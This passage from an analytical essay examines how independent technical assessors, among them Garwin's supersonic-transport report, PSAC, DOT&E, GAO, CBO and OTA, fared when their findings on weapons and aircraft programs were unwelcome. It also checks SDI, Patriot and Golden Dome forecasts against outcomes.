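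Because Garwin's report stayed secret, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, could describe it as he wished. DuBridge had sat on the committee that praised the Bureau of Standards in 1953. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidize a plane that was neither commercially attractive nor acceptable to the public. A year later he told a senator that he now shared the president's faith in American industry to solve the remaining problems. He also told Reuss in a written reply that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin report was "highly critical." The report had recommended ending the program, but Reuss could not check because DuBridge would not let him see it.

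DuBridge's public mention of the report led congressional committees to invite Garwin to testify. Garwin explained how the aviation agency had issued easier specifications each time Boeing failed to meet the old ones. His most quoted remark was that one supersonic transport would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He was comparing 125 decibels of perceived noise with the 108 allowed for a jumbo jet, and each 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy:

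10^((125 − 108) ÷ 10) ≈ 50

Garwin's figure was arithmetically correct, but it was more alarming than a comparison of how noisy the planes would seem. On the same scale, an extra 10 decibels represents only a doubling of perceived noisiness, so a listener would have judged the new plane about three times as noisy as a jumbo jet.

In 1970 the House voted to continue the program by a margin of four votes, but in December the Senate rejected the funding 52 to 41. The project ended about four months later. Garwin deserves only part of the credit. William Shurcliff, a scientist in Boston, had spent his evenings since 1967 running a league against the sonic boom, using only public information. By 1970 the plane was an election issue. Garwin's time as a presidential adviser drew attention to his testimony, and the campaign by Shurcliff and his allies gave senators a reason to listen to it.

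Two environmentalists had meanwhile sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that gives the public access to many government records. The White House argued that the report was private advice to the president. In *Soucie v. David*, Bazelon (1971), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the law covered the science adviser's office as an agency because evaluating federal programs was part of its job. Policy recommendations might stay private, but factual material generally could not unless it was entangled with the president's deliberations or another exemption applied. The government released the report that August, months after Congress had ended the airplane program, and ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971) recorded the end of the case.

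### Officials who quoted their silent advisers

The dispute over missile defense in the same years shows more clearly how officials can use advisers who are not free to answer. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, brought the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. All except John Foster, the serving research director, advised against deploying a defense. Johnson ordered one anyway, after Nixon threatened to make the lack of one an issue in the next election. When McNamara announced a light system to defend against Chinese missiles, he cited the scientists' opposition to a heavy system against Soviet ones. He did not mention that all of them except Foster had opposed the light system too.

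Nixon adapted Johnson's system and renamed it Safeguard. *Advice and Dissent* describes how his officials defended it before a Senate subcommittee in 1969 and 1970. When Senator William Fulbright asked which independent scientists supported the plan, the defense secretary promised him a list. The subcommittee invited four people from the list. Bronk, who had stood up for Astin in 1953, declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified." The other three supported deployment but did not try to answer the critics' technical objections. One of them, Gordon MacDonald, belonged to PSAC. Nearly all the committee's other members thought Safeguard senseless, but the White House had asked them all to keep their views confidential.

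David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, told the senators that he had talked to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky, who considered the deployment unwise, testified that they had met by accident at an airport and spoken for about half an hour. The Pentagon also listed PSAC as a whole among the experts it had consulted, but officials later admitted that they had consulted it three days after Nixon announced his decision.

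In June 1970 Foster told the subcommittee that a panel of scientists, some of them opponents of Safeguard, had reported that the equipment would "do the job" the Pentagon wanted. He said he had asked them to leave politics aside, and implied that the Senate's own witnesses had not. The report was confidential, but two members of the panel, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that the panel had taken no such position. After they testified, the Pentagon had little reason to keep the report secret, and it came out in July. The panel had concluded that Nixon's main purpose for Safeguard, defending American missile bases, could be achieved more cost-effectively in another way. Its members had not agreed on whether Safeguard would protect the population from a Chinese attack.

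### Whether a confidential adviser may speak

A president has good reason to want advisers who keep quiet. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result in the Garwin case, Judge Wilkey argued that officials need private advice because people speak less frankly when they expect disclosure. He added that the president, not the staff, answers to the public for a decision. When DuBridge changed his mind about the airliner, he said that the president could take a broader view than any single adviser. An expert on sonic booms may know little about the trade balance or relations with Britain and France, which were building a rival plane.

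If advisers campaign against decisions that went against them, presidents may choose loyal people instead or stop asking for advice. An adviser who speaks out could help defeat one bad program but leave nobody to object to the next one.

These arguments are much weaker when officials have already used the advice in public. DuBridge wanted to keep the Garwin report confidential and also wanted people to believe that it was not very critical. The White House let MacDonald support Safeguard while asking his colleagues to stay silent. Under such rules the public hears a biased sample of the advice, and only the advisers could correct the record.

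The advisers also disclosed less than their critics often assumed. Garwin testified about the airplane and left the report for the government to release. Drell and Goldberger corrected a false account of a panel on which they had served. Both actions seem defensible, and the second is very hard to object to. Garwin's letters to newspapers, television appearances and visits to individual supporters of the program are harder to justify, because he had moved from answering Congress's questions to campaigning while he still advised the president. He could have resigned first, which would have ended his influence inside the White House, but the White House had already rejected his panel's main recommendation.

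Advisers were still arguing over the problem years later. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* described it as a dilemma in which their advice has to be confidential to be useful, but their authority depends on the public accepting their expertise.

Nixon abolished PSAC and the science adviser's office in early 1973. Some of the adviser's duties passed to Guyford Stever, then director of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. Stever later recalled in *In War and Peace* (2002) that the White House was determined to get rid of its entire science apparatus. The transfer lowered the standing of the work. When Kennedy set up the adviser's office in 1962, he took the duty of evaluating other agencies' programs away from the foundation, reasoning that an agency of equal rank could not do it satisfactorily.

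The abolition may have been largely punishment for Garwin's testimony, although the decision came almost two years after the airliner's defeat. HuffPost's *When A President Banishes Science From The White House* attributes it to Nixon's growing impatience with scientific advice in general and to the resignation of his second science adviser, Edward David. The court's ruling may also have contributed, since it made the office less useful to a president who wanted evaluations kept private.

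### A testing office with a line to Congress

In the early 1980s, a group of legislators from both parties suspected that the military services were buying weapons based on tests that the weapons' own developers had arranged. Over the Pentagon's objections, they got Congress to create the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The director judges whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them under realistic conditions.

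The director is a civilian whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The president may remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The law provides for access to the department's test data and lets the director report to the defense secretary without any other official's approval. The director sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time and, for a major weapon, must send Congress an assessment before the Pentagon moves to full production. Unlike Garwin, the director can tell Congress that a program is failing without waiting for an invitation. The administration was slow to fill the post, however, and the first director did not take office until 1985.

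Philip Coyle, who held the post from 1994 to 2001, assessed the national missile defense system that President Clinton was considering deploying by 2005. In a report of August 2000, he concluded that the testing so far did not justify deciding to deploy it. The program was behind schedule, and its flight tests had been too simple to show how the system would perform against an attack with realistic decoys. Coyle recommended harder and more frequent tests, which a supporter of the program could accept, and he did not call missile defense impossible.

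On September 1 Clinton left the decision to his successor, saying that he did not have enough confidence in the technology or in the effectiveness of the whole system. His reasoning was close to Coyle's. Clinton might have waited even without Coyle's report, because the interceptors had missed in two of their three attempts, most recently that July, and Russia and several American allies objected to the plan. But the report made it harder for anyone in the department to tell him that the system was ready.

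Coyle testified to a House subcommittee a week later, and Representative John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for the full report. The Pentagon did not hand it over until mid-2001, after repeated requests. By then Coyle had left office and a new administration was pressing ahead with missile defense. The delay exposed a gap in the law. The director must send Congress certain regular reports, but Coyle had written this one for the Pentagon's internal review of whether to deploy. Legislators could therefore hear his views in testimony but had trouble getting the evidence behind them.

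In May 2025, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office to shrink from 94 civilian and military staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that the law did not require, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. News reports citing unnamed officials linked the decision to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, which President Trump had presented to the public a week earlier.

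Both explanations could be true. Hegseth was cutting staff across the department, and any large office may duplicate some work. But efficiency doesn't easily explain why the testing office lost half its people just as the Pentagon began one of its most expensive and technically uncertain programs. Claims from unnamed officials are weak evidence of a motive, so the link to Golden Dome remains plausible but unproven. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might not be able to oversee critical programs adequately.

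Hegseth's order did not change the law. The director still had to report to Congress every year, and the Pentagon still needed the director's assessment before putting a major weapon into full production. But with more than 200 programs to watch, 46 people have to choose which tests to follow closely. An office in that position can lose most of its value even if no one alters its reports, because its staff cannot report on tests they have not examined.

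### What allies, access and law each protected

The table sets out how the three assessors stood on the five questions.

| Question | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | PSAC, 1969 to 1973 | DOT&E, 2000 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The president, in practice on the commerce secretary's word | The president | The president, with Senate consent and a duty to explain a removal |
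| Who pays? | Congress and the military, for the most part | The White House | Congress, but the defense secretary can cut the staff |
| Who grants access? | Nobody had to: the Bureau could test the product itself | The White House and the agencies | The law |
| Who reviews the draft? | The Bureau, then also the Commerce Department | The science adviser passed it to the president | The Pentagon checks for secrets but cannot change the verdict |
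| Who decides on publication? | The Bureau, until Sheaffer stopped it | The White House, until a court intervened | The law for regular reports, the Pentagon for others |

Outside allies saved Astin under unusually good conditions. Weeks had dismissed one well-liked man, on a known date, over a finding that scientists could defend without a security clearance. Weeks also needed the scientists' help to end the quarrel. The same allies achieved nothing lasting on the impounded pamphlets, which were a less dramatic grievance. A staff cut is even harder to rally against because there is no single wronged person to defend. DOT&E had no Senate-confirmed director in May 2025, so the president's duty to explain a removal did not apply.

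Confidential access gave PSAC's members knowledge and later made their testimony worth hearing, but it did not protect them. Officials could invoke the committee's authority while withholding its conclusions, and when some members objected in public, the president was free to dispense with them.

DOT&E's legal protections have lasted longer than PSAC did, and they gave Coyle, unlike Astin or Garwin, a recognized duty to tell Congress about a failing program. The protections worked best where Congress had specified a report, a recipient and a deadline. The law also entitles the director to "sufficient" staff but doesn't specify how many, and in 2025 the defense secretary set the staff at 46 people.

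## Did the contested assessments turn out to be right?

Legal protection can keep assessors in office even when their findings are wrong. We can now check the claims made in the SDI disputes, because people on both sides gave specific dates and quantities in the 1980s. The record favors the skeptics but doesn't fully settle the argument, because the government cut the program back before its hardest claims were tested.

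### What each side said would happen

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) had the most definite timetable. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Spencer, Walter and Baird, 1993), a GAO review of the beam-weapon programs, describes a 1984 plan that called for about $5.7 billion over six years. The SDIO expected to be ready for large demonstrations of lasers and particle beams by 1990, and the Pentagon would decide by 1992 whether to go ahead. In its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), the SDIO reported "no technological barriers" to showing that the designs for the first-phase interceptors would work.

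The skeptics' forecasts were less precise. Carter called a near-perfect defense too remote to plan on but set no date. For more modest goals, he thought interceptors striking warheads in midcourse or at re-entry carried less technical risk than beam weapons and would probably arrive sooner. In the summary of their 1987 study for the American Physical Society, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues expected it to take a decade or more just to learn whether beam weapons could be effective. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment added dates based on optimistic assumptions, including more money for beam weapons than Congress had so far provided.

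| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| SDIO, 1984: ready to demonstrate beam weapons by 1990 | In 1993 the SDIO still wanted four more years |
| Carter, 1984: a near-perfect defense is too remote to plan on | No country has one |
| Carter, 1984: midcourse or re-entry interceptors would probably come before beam weapons | The United States fielded midcourse interceptors in 2004 and has no beam weapon against long-range missiles |
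| American Physical Society, 1987: a decade or more before an informed decision on beam weapons | The evidence was still incomplete in 1997 |
| OTA, 1988: first phase possible between 1995 and 2000 at best | No interceptors in orbit by 2000 |
| OTA, 1988: beam weapons possible between 2005 and 2015, with more money | No such weapons, but the money never came |
| OTA, 1988: a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically in its first war | Nobody built the system |

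### What became of the weapons

The first phase would have put hundreds of satellites in orbit, each carrying about ten small interceptors. The SDIO later switched to thousands of independent interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles, and the Clinton administration ended that work in 1993. The ground-based half did better. An early interceptor hit a mock warhead in January 1991 but missed in its next test, in March 1992. The interceptors now in Alaska and California descend from it.

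Among the beam weapons, the excimer laser provides the clearest test of the physicists' judgment. It was the subject of their sharpest dispute with Canavan, and the SDIO dropped it in 1989 after spending $159 million. Spencer and colleagues attribute the decision to technical difficulties in a test, low electrical efficiency and difficulty sending such a short-wavelength beam through the atmosphere. They do not list lack of money as a reason. The physicists' estimate had depended on how badly the air would blur the beam, so the decision supports them, although it does not establish their exact figure.

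The SDIO had a success with chemical lasers. The physicists had warned that the best existing design would be hard to enlarge. Between 1990 and 1992, a new laser called Alpha produced a megawatt-class beam of the quality the 1984 plan required, and the SDIO said the design could be scaled up to the power of a weapon. Alpha had cost $279 million, against a planned $162 million. But it was well short of the 20 megawatts that Carter and the physicists had assumed, and the SDIO had not yet joined it to its large mirror and beam controls. The Pentagon did that in 1997, seven years late, and in 2002 it gave up its plan to fly a laser in space.

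The iodine laser improved the most. The physicists had recorded only 5 kilowatts in 1987 and said that a ground-based weapon with relay mirrors in space would need at least 100,000 times more. The Air Force later put an iodine laser of about one megawatt in a Boeing 747, and in February 2010 it destroyed a missile in flight while the missile's engine was still burning. The laser's power had increased 200-fold in 23 years but was still only 1/500 of the physicists' minimum. That minimum is too strict a standard for an aircraft, which would fly much closer to the launch. Even so, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that the aircraft needed a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful, and the Pentagon canceled the project in 2011.

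The physicists and the SDIO were each partly right about the free-electron laser. Los Alamos later showed that the electron source the SDIO had cited against the physicists in 1987 was bright enough for a weapon. But by 1993 the SDIO still had physics problems to solve, and the Army, which was about to take over the laser, had decided not to fund it.

### Was the program starved or mistaken?

SDI's defenders reply, plausibly, that Congress never gave the program the money it asked for, so the delays can't be used to judge the technology. The SDIO was already making this argument in 1988, when it told Congress that budget cuts had slowed parts of the program by one to two years.

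Spencer and colleagues compared what the SDIO had planned in 1984 with what it received through fiscal 1993, which makes it possible to check the reply. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows how many of the 1984 plan's objectives the SDIO had met.

| Program | Planned | Received | Share of plan | Objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based chemical laser | 1,121 | 873 | 78% | 3 of 4 |
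| Ground-based lasers | 1,721 | 1,244 | 72% | 1 of 5 |
| Particle beams | 747 | 840 | 112% | 4 of 8 |
| Tracking and aiming | 1,298 | 1,584 | 122% | Some |
| Nuclear-powered beams | 136 | 138 | 101% | Not listed |
| Concept studies and support | 630 | 206 | 33% | Not listed |
| Total | 5,653 | 4,885 | 86% | |

The program received 86 percent of its planned funding. More than half of the shortfall was in concept studies and support, and the weapons and their aiming systems received 93 percent of what the SDIO had said they needed. The particle beam received more than planned but met half its objectives. The SDIO had developed a lightweight magnetic telescope for the beam and a way to sense where it pointed, but not an accelerator that could be scaled up to the planned power or a power source light enough for space. The physicists had identified beam power as the main gap six years earlier.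 Tracking and aiming also received more than planned, but still lacked long-range fine tracking and the software to control the weapons.

These figures make it unlikely that money was the whole problem, but they understate the shortage. The plan covered six years, but the spending took nine. The SDIO pointed out that inflation reduced the value of the later dollars and that a stretched-out program costs more than an efficient one. Annual funding peaked at $827 million in fiscal 1988 and fell to $162 million in 1993. Some work stopped for purely financial reasons. In 1989 the SDIO ended a $42 million contract for the optics of a ground-based laser. It also stopped construction at the laser's planned site in New Mexico, after building little more than a road, some offices and water lines.

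The length of the delay gives another rough check. In 1993 the SDIO estimated that it needed four more years and $777 million before it could decide on demonstrations, which moved the decision from 1990 to 1997. It attributed one or two of those seven years to cuts up to 1988. Later cuts must explain some of the rest, but nobody can say how many years the lasers would have needed with full funding. The new date was exactly ten years after the physicists had asked for a decade or more. Even that date was optimistic, because the SDIO had requested only $103 million for the following year, and at that rate it would have taken until about 2001 to spend $777 million.

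GAO did not verify the SDIO's claims about its progress. Any exaggeration would probably have made the program look more successful, so the SDIO's admissions that it missed objectives are the most reliable part of the record. Theories of expert advice predict that such admissions from a program's owner will persuade its supporters.

### Why cancellation settles so little

In 1984 Carter wrote that nobody could prove a perfect defense impossible, just as nobody could prove that the United States and the Soviet Union would still be enemies in the next century. The Soviet Union dissolved seven years later. By then, President George H. W. Bush had redirected SDI toward defending against small attacks, and in 1992 Congress told the Pentagon to move long-term research, such as work on beam weapons, out of the SDIO unless national security required otherwise.

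This makes the absence of a space laser today very weak evidence about who was right in 1987. Suppose, purely for illustration, that if the pessimists were right no laser weapon would exist by 2000, and that if they were wrong a fully funded program would have had a 50 percent chance of producing one. If the program runs to the end and fails, the likelihood ratio is

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

and an undecided reader's belief in the pessimists should rise from 50 percent to 67. If Congress cancels the program early, there will be no weapon whoever was right. The ratio is then 1, and the reader has learned nothing.

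Cancellation also depended partly on the forecasts, because legislators who believed the skeptics had a reason to cut the budget. The cuts helped make the skeptics' predicted dates come true. The best evidence is therefore what the program achieved while it had money, so the results from the excimer laser and the particle beam count for more than what happened in the 30 years that followed.

### Patriot: a weapon that fought and still left a dispute

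Even after Patriot was used in the 1991 Gulf War, in front of television cameras, experts could not agree on how many Scuds it had stopped.

On February 15, 1991, President Bush told workers at the factory that built Patriot that it had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. After the war, the Army claimed success against about 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50 percent over Israel. In April 1992 it lowered those rates to about 70 and 40 percent. These successes included Scuds that Patriots had only knocked off course, which may be enough to protect a desert airfield but is much less adequate over a city like Tel Aviv.

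GAO reviewed the Army's evidence that September. For only about 9 percent of engagements, it found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead, such as Patriot fragments in Scud debris or radar data showing wreckage in the air. The Army had told GAO that it was highly confident of warhead kills in roughly 25 percent. In the other 16 percent, the records showed that a Patriot had come close to a Scud, but not that it had destroyed the warhead. The 9 percent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of a kill, though people sometimes quote it as Patriot's success rate. GAO concluded that the data could not show how well Patriot had performed.

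Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, thought he could do better with television news footage. He and his colleague George Lewis went through it frame by frame and saw Patriots exploding in empty sky while Scuds continued to the ground. Postol told Congress in April 1992 that the Patriot's success rate was probably below 10 percent and might be zero.

His critics, who included the physicist Peter Zimmerman and an official of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, answered that ordinary video was too slow for this work. It records 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at about 2 km per second moves

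2,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 67 meters

between one frame and the next. A Patriot had to explode within a few meters of its target, so the video could not distinguish a hit from a near miss. This is a serious objection to any claim about close encounters. It matters less when the Patriot explodes hundreds of meters away, or when the Scud's glowing trail continues undisturbed to an explosion on the ground, and Postol and Lewis said that they had many such cases. A panel organized through the American Physical Society later examined the argument and largely supported their method. One of its members was O'Dean Judd, a former chief scientist of the SDIO. The videos covered only some of the engagements, however, so they could not give a rate for the whole war.

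Better records would have settled most of this dispute, but American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Scuds added to the confusion by breaking up as they fell. Observers on the ground could mistake this for an interception, and it gave the Patriots several pieces to target.

The war also provided a small test of OTA's worry about software. Patriot's computer measured time in tenths of a second, and a tiny rounding error grew the longer it ran. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for a Scud more than half a kilometer from its actual position. On February 25, 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire for this reason, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. The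 failure fits OTA's observation that large software systems become dependable only after long use and repeated correction, though one failure in a much simpler system cannot confirm OTA's forecast about SDI.

### The homeland system's test record

Tests are easier to judge than battles because engineers can instrument them in advance. The ground-based system's record of 11 successes in 20 tests is therefore much less controversial than Patriot's record in combat, though critics and the Missile Defense Agency still disagree about how realistic the tests were.

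The overall rate also hides a change over time. All three tests between 2010 and the middle of 2013 failed. The next four, in June 2014, May 2017, March 2019 and December 2023, all succeeded, and the 2017 test was the first against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. If the true success rate had stayed at 55 percent, the chance of four successes in a row would be

0.55⁴ ≈ 9 percent

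so the system may well have improved. But four scripted tests in almost ten years are too few to establish by how much. Coyle asked in 2000 for harder and more frequent tests, and the lack of them is the main reason that his doubts about decoys remain neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Two prices for Golden Dome

The forecasts in the Golden Dome dispute can't yet be checked against outcomes. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that in May 2025 President Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish within three years. Guetlein later raised the figure to $185 billion. In May 2026, CBO estimated the cost at $1.191 trillion in 2026 dollars. That is more than six times Guetlein's figure, although CBO's estimate covers twice as many years and a different design.

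In CBO's estimate, interceptors in orbit account for most of the total cost and about 70 percent of the cost of acquiring the system. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors, which could engage only ten targets at once. That is 780 in orbit for each missile they could attack, because most of them, like Carter's lasers, would be out of range at any moment. The ratio is much higher than Carter's 10.7 because an interceptor has to be far closer to the missile than a laser does.

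Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) puts this part of the system at about $730 billion and reports that Guetlein has conceded it may be too expensive to build. Without it, CBO's estimate would be roughly $460 billion, still about two and a half times his figure. The longer period explains part of that gap, and differences in design may explain the rest. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, requested the estimate, which gives supporters a reason to be suspicious of what CBO was asked but not of how it did the calculations.

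If the administration builds less than the executive order describes, it could stay within $185 billion without proving CBO wrong. Hussein (2026) reported that CBO called its work an illustration, not an estimate of the administration's plan. To learn from the outcome, legislators would need the administration to publish a design now, with a date and a list of what the money is supposed to buy. The SDIO's 1984 plan had all of these for beam weapons, and without it GAO could not have tested the claim that they were starved of funds.

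### Whether people believed the right assessments

Credibility was only loosely related to accuracy. The most widely believed claim, that Patriot had stopped nearly every Scud, was the least accurate. Carter's paper met with a demand that it be withdrawn, but nothing since 1984 has contradicted its main conclusion.

The physicists' 1987 study is the best example of an assessment that was both believed and right. The SDIO praised its technical chapters, and six years later the SDIO's own list of unfinished work resembled the physicists' list of gaps. The parts that readers could compare with laboratory results were the most credible and have held up best. The study's ten-year forecast, which readers had to take on trust, also looks right, but the budget cuts make it impossible to give the physicists full credit for it.

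These famous disputes are too few to support a general rule, but they suggest that assessors should not count on events to prove them right in time to influence the debate. GAO published its review of the beam weapons in June 1993, six weeks after the defense secretary had dropped the name Strategic Defense Initiative, and by then few people still needed persuading.

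## Comparing advisory bodies: why some survived

OTA had given 1995 as the earliest date for a first-phase missile shield. Congress closed the office in September of that year, before anyone could check the forecast. GAO, which had also published unwelcome findings about missile defense, stayed open. So did CBO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers legislators' questions on any subject. All four agencies worked for the same legislators, so comparing them is one of the few ways to find out what helps an assessor survive.

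### An agency with many masters

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bimber argues that whether expert bodies take sides depends on the institutions they serve. A president's adviser serves one person, who can reward loyalty and shut out dissenters, as Nixon did. An agency of Congress serves hundreds of members from two parties, any of whom may control its budget after the next election, so it has a practical reason to be neutral even if everyone on its staff votes the same way.

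How strong that reason is depends on how often power changes hands. Suppose an office that favors one party is safe while that party governs and closes when it loses, and that the chance of this is 20 percent at each election. The office's chance of lasting through ten elections is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent

An advisory body risks much less by taking a party's side if that party almost never loses. Democrats controlled the House from before OTA opened until its last year, though Republicans ran the Senate from 1981 to 1987. OTA therefore had a weaker reason to be neutral than the theory suggests, and Republicans had some reason to suspect it of favoring Democrats.

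Bimber tested his theory by following OTA's dealings with Congress throughout its existence and wrote shorter accounts of the other three agencies. OTA's early years are especially useful because the office behaved very differently then than it did later, even though its board was evenly split in both periods. In the mid-1970s, several board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* quotes Bimber's judgment that this hurt OTA's reputation among conservatives and among liberals who were not on the board.

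Oversight by a board of legislators threatened the survival of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1977. Its first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned amid reports that the board's chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted the job for an aide. Both men denied it, but a Republican member quit the board a week later and complained that Kennedy had made OTA a "one-man operation." The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on choosing his own staff. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget, Peterson said he would rather have half the money and a credible organization.

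John Gibbons, who became OTA's director in 1979, kept the office from endorsing legislation. In 1991, a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, reported that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* cites this finding and attributes OTA's credibility to its refusal to take firm stands.

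This history supports Bimber's claim that taking sides was dangerous for an agency of Congress. It also shows that a balanced board was not enough to keep OTA neutral, because the board had been balanced during the patronage years too. Having many masters gave OTA a motive to be neutral, but it became neutral only after the director gained control of hiring. Who appoints the staff therefore matters as well as who appoints the director.

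Four agencies are too few to show by comparison alone why one of them closed. Imagine a list of features that have nothing to do with survival, each of which an agency has or lacks by the toss of a coin. The chance that a given feature separates OTA from all three of the others is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

so a list of eight irrelevant features should contain, on average, one that seems to explain the closure perfectly. OTA was the smallest of the four, the only one that specialized in technology and the only one with a governing board of legislators. Any of these could be the explanation, or none. What people said and did in 1995 is better evidence.

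Bimber's theory is about how an agency behaves, not how long it lasts, so the closure doesn't refute it. But if neutrality doesn't help an agency survive, it has much less reason to be neutral.

### How Congress closed OTA

The 1994 elections gave Republicans control of both houses for the first time in 40 years, after a campaign that promised to cut spending. In March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, the Florida Republican in charge of the Senate bill funding Congress itself, said he would end OTA's funding. *On the Edge* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) reports that the office then had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million. That was less than 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself, but 11 percent of the $200 million that Senate leaders wanted to save.

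In June the House took up its own bill, which included no money for OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed keeping a smaller version inside CRS for $15 million. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the plan lost 213 to 214, and Democrats accused the Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. The next day the leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the House approved the plan 220 to 204.

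The Senate rejected a similar rescue in July by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators for the two houses then dropped the House's plan, and OTA closed on September 29.

The law gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) independence in getting information and appointing a director, but this did not keep the office open once Congress stopped funding it. The 1972 act that created OTA was never repealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). OTA still has a legal right to information from federal agencies and a legal procedure for choosing a director, but it has no money to hire one.

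### Was it revenge?

Many of OTA's admirers believe Republicans closed it as punishment for its work on SDI. Some Republicans did resent that work. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina called it "both pernicious and distorted" in 1988. The New Atlantis found that many leading Republicans thought OTA was too liberal, though they rarely said so in public.

Memories of the closure have shifted, however. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, told Duffany for *Bring back the OTA* (2025) that the office got into trouble partly because of its highly visible studies of subjects like SDI. But in a 1995 article, published a week after OTA was cut from Congress's budget, Morgan had said that the office "was small, and it got lost in the dust" of a rush to cut government. The 1995 account is probably the better guide to what people thought at the time.

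OTA's defenders are stronger evidence against revenge as the motive for closing it. If SDI had been the main reason, the Republicans who had quarreled with OTA over it should have led the attack. But Ted Stevens, who had warned Gibbons in 1984 that he might destroy the office, and Orrin Hatch, who had asked for an ethics investigation, both sponsored the Senate effort to save it, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). Hatch had also fought Peterson over a proposed study of population growth and contraception. In the House, Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican and a leading supporter of missile defense, called the closure shortsighted.

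Stevens and Hatch were unusual because they had served on OTA's board for years and knew its staff. A newly elected Republican who knew the office only by reputation would have found it easier to believe that it was biased. Resentment over SDI may well have lost OTA some votes, which mattered in a House that divided 213 to 214, but it doesn't seem to be why the leaders chose OTA as a target.

### Was it a symbol?

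*The Death of an Agency* (Bimber, 1998) argued that governments find it hard to abolish agencies because people come to depend on them. Bimber called OTA's closure an exercise in "budget symbolism." The new majority had promised to abolish some agencies, and he argued that it picked OTA because its budget was tiny, few voters had heard of it, and no organized group would fight for it.

The numbers fit this explanation well. Federal spending was about $1.5 trillion a year, so closing OTA saved

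$22 million ÷ $1.5 trillion ≈ 0.0015 percent

The House's plan would have saved $7 million and cut 50 jobs. Closing OTA completely saved another $15 million, which made no difference to the deficit but let the leaders say they had eliminated a whole agency. They kept pressing for closure even after the House had voted for the cheaper version of OTA. Revenge could also explain this, but it fits less well with what Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the House bill, told his colleagues: "I admit OTA has done a good job."

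Packard's stated reason for defunding OTA was that CRS and GAO could do the same work. That can't explain why Congress defunded OTA when it did, because legislators had made the same complaint since they debated the 1972 act, and Congress had funded OTA anyway. The claim was also doubtful. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, told the Senate that 58 percent of OTA's staff held doctorates, compared with 4 percent of GAO's.

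### Was OTA too neutral?

The third explanation is that OTA avoided offense so successfully that nobody needed it. While OTA was still open, Kunkle (1995) noted in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the office had to stay out of controversies to earn a reputation for being unbiased, but that doing so risked making it invisible. Cato Unbound went further and argued that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the backing of one party.

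A partisan Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) seems unlikely to have survived either. Its most likely backers, the Democrats, had just lost both houses of Congress, and an office known for helping them would have had few Republican friends in 1995. The real OTA had enough to win a vote in the House. OTA records show that every member of its board, from either party, defended it publicly. Neutrality gained OTA defenders in both parties, but too few to save it.

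Kunkle also exaggerated how quiet the office had become. The 1988 SDI report was hardly an attempt to avoid controversy, and a 1990 study of unconventional cancer treatments drew protesters to OTA's offices. CBO was just as careful to avoid recommendations, and it survived. In this explanation, only the claim that few legislators needed OTA holds up, and that could have been true whether or not OTA was neutral.

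### Work that Congress could not drop

CBO has angered the leaders of both parties. In 1994 it reported that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its first years, although the White House had promised a reduction. In 2017 it estimated that Republican plans to replace the 2010 health law would increase the number of people without insurance by more than 20 million. Some House Republicans then proposed to abolish the CBO division that makes cost estimates, but the House rejected the proposal, 309 to 116.

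Congress would struggle without CBO's cost estimates. The law requires CBO to produce one for almost every bill that a committee approves, and the rules that limit spending rely on them. A majority that closed CBO would have to get its numbers from somewhere else, and the minority would dispute them. Legislators who detest a particular estimate can therefore still want to keep the office.

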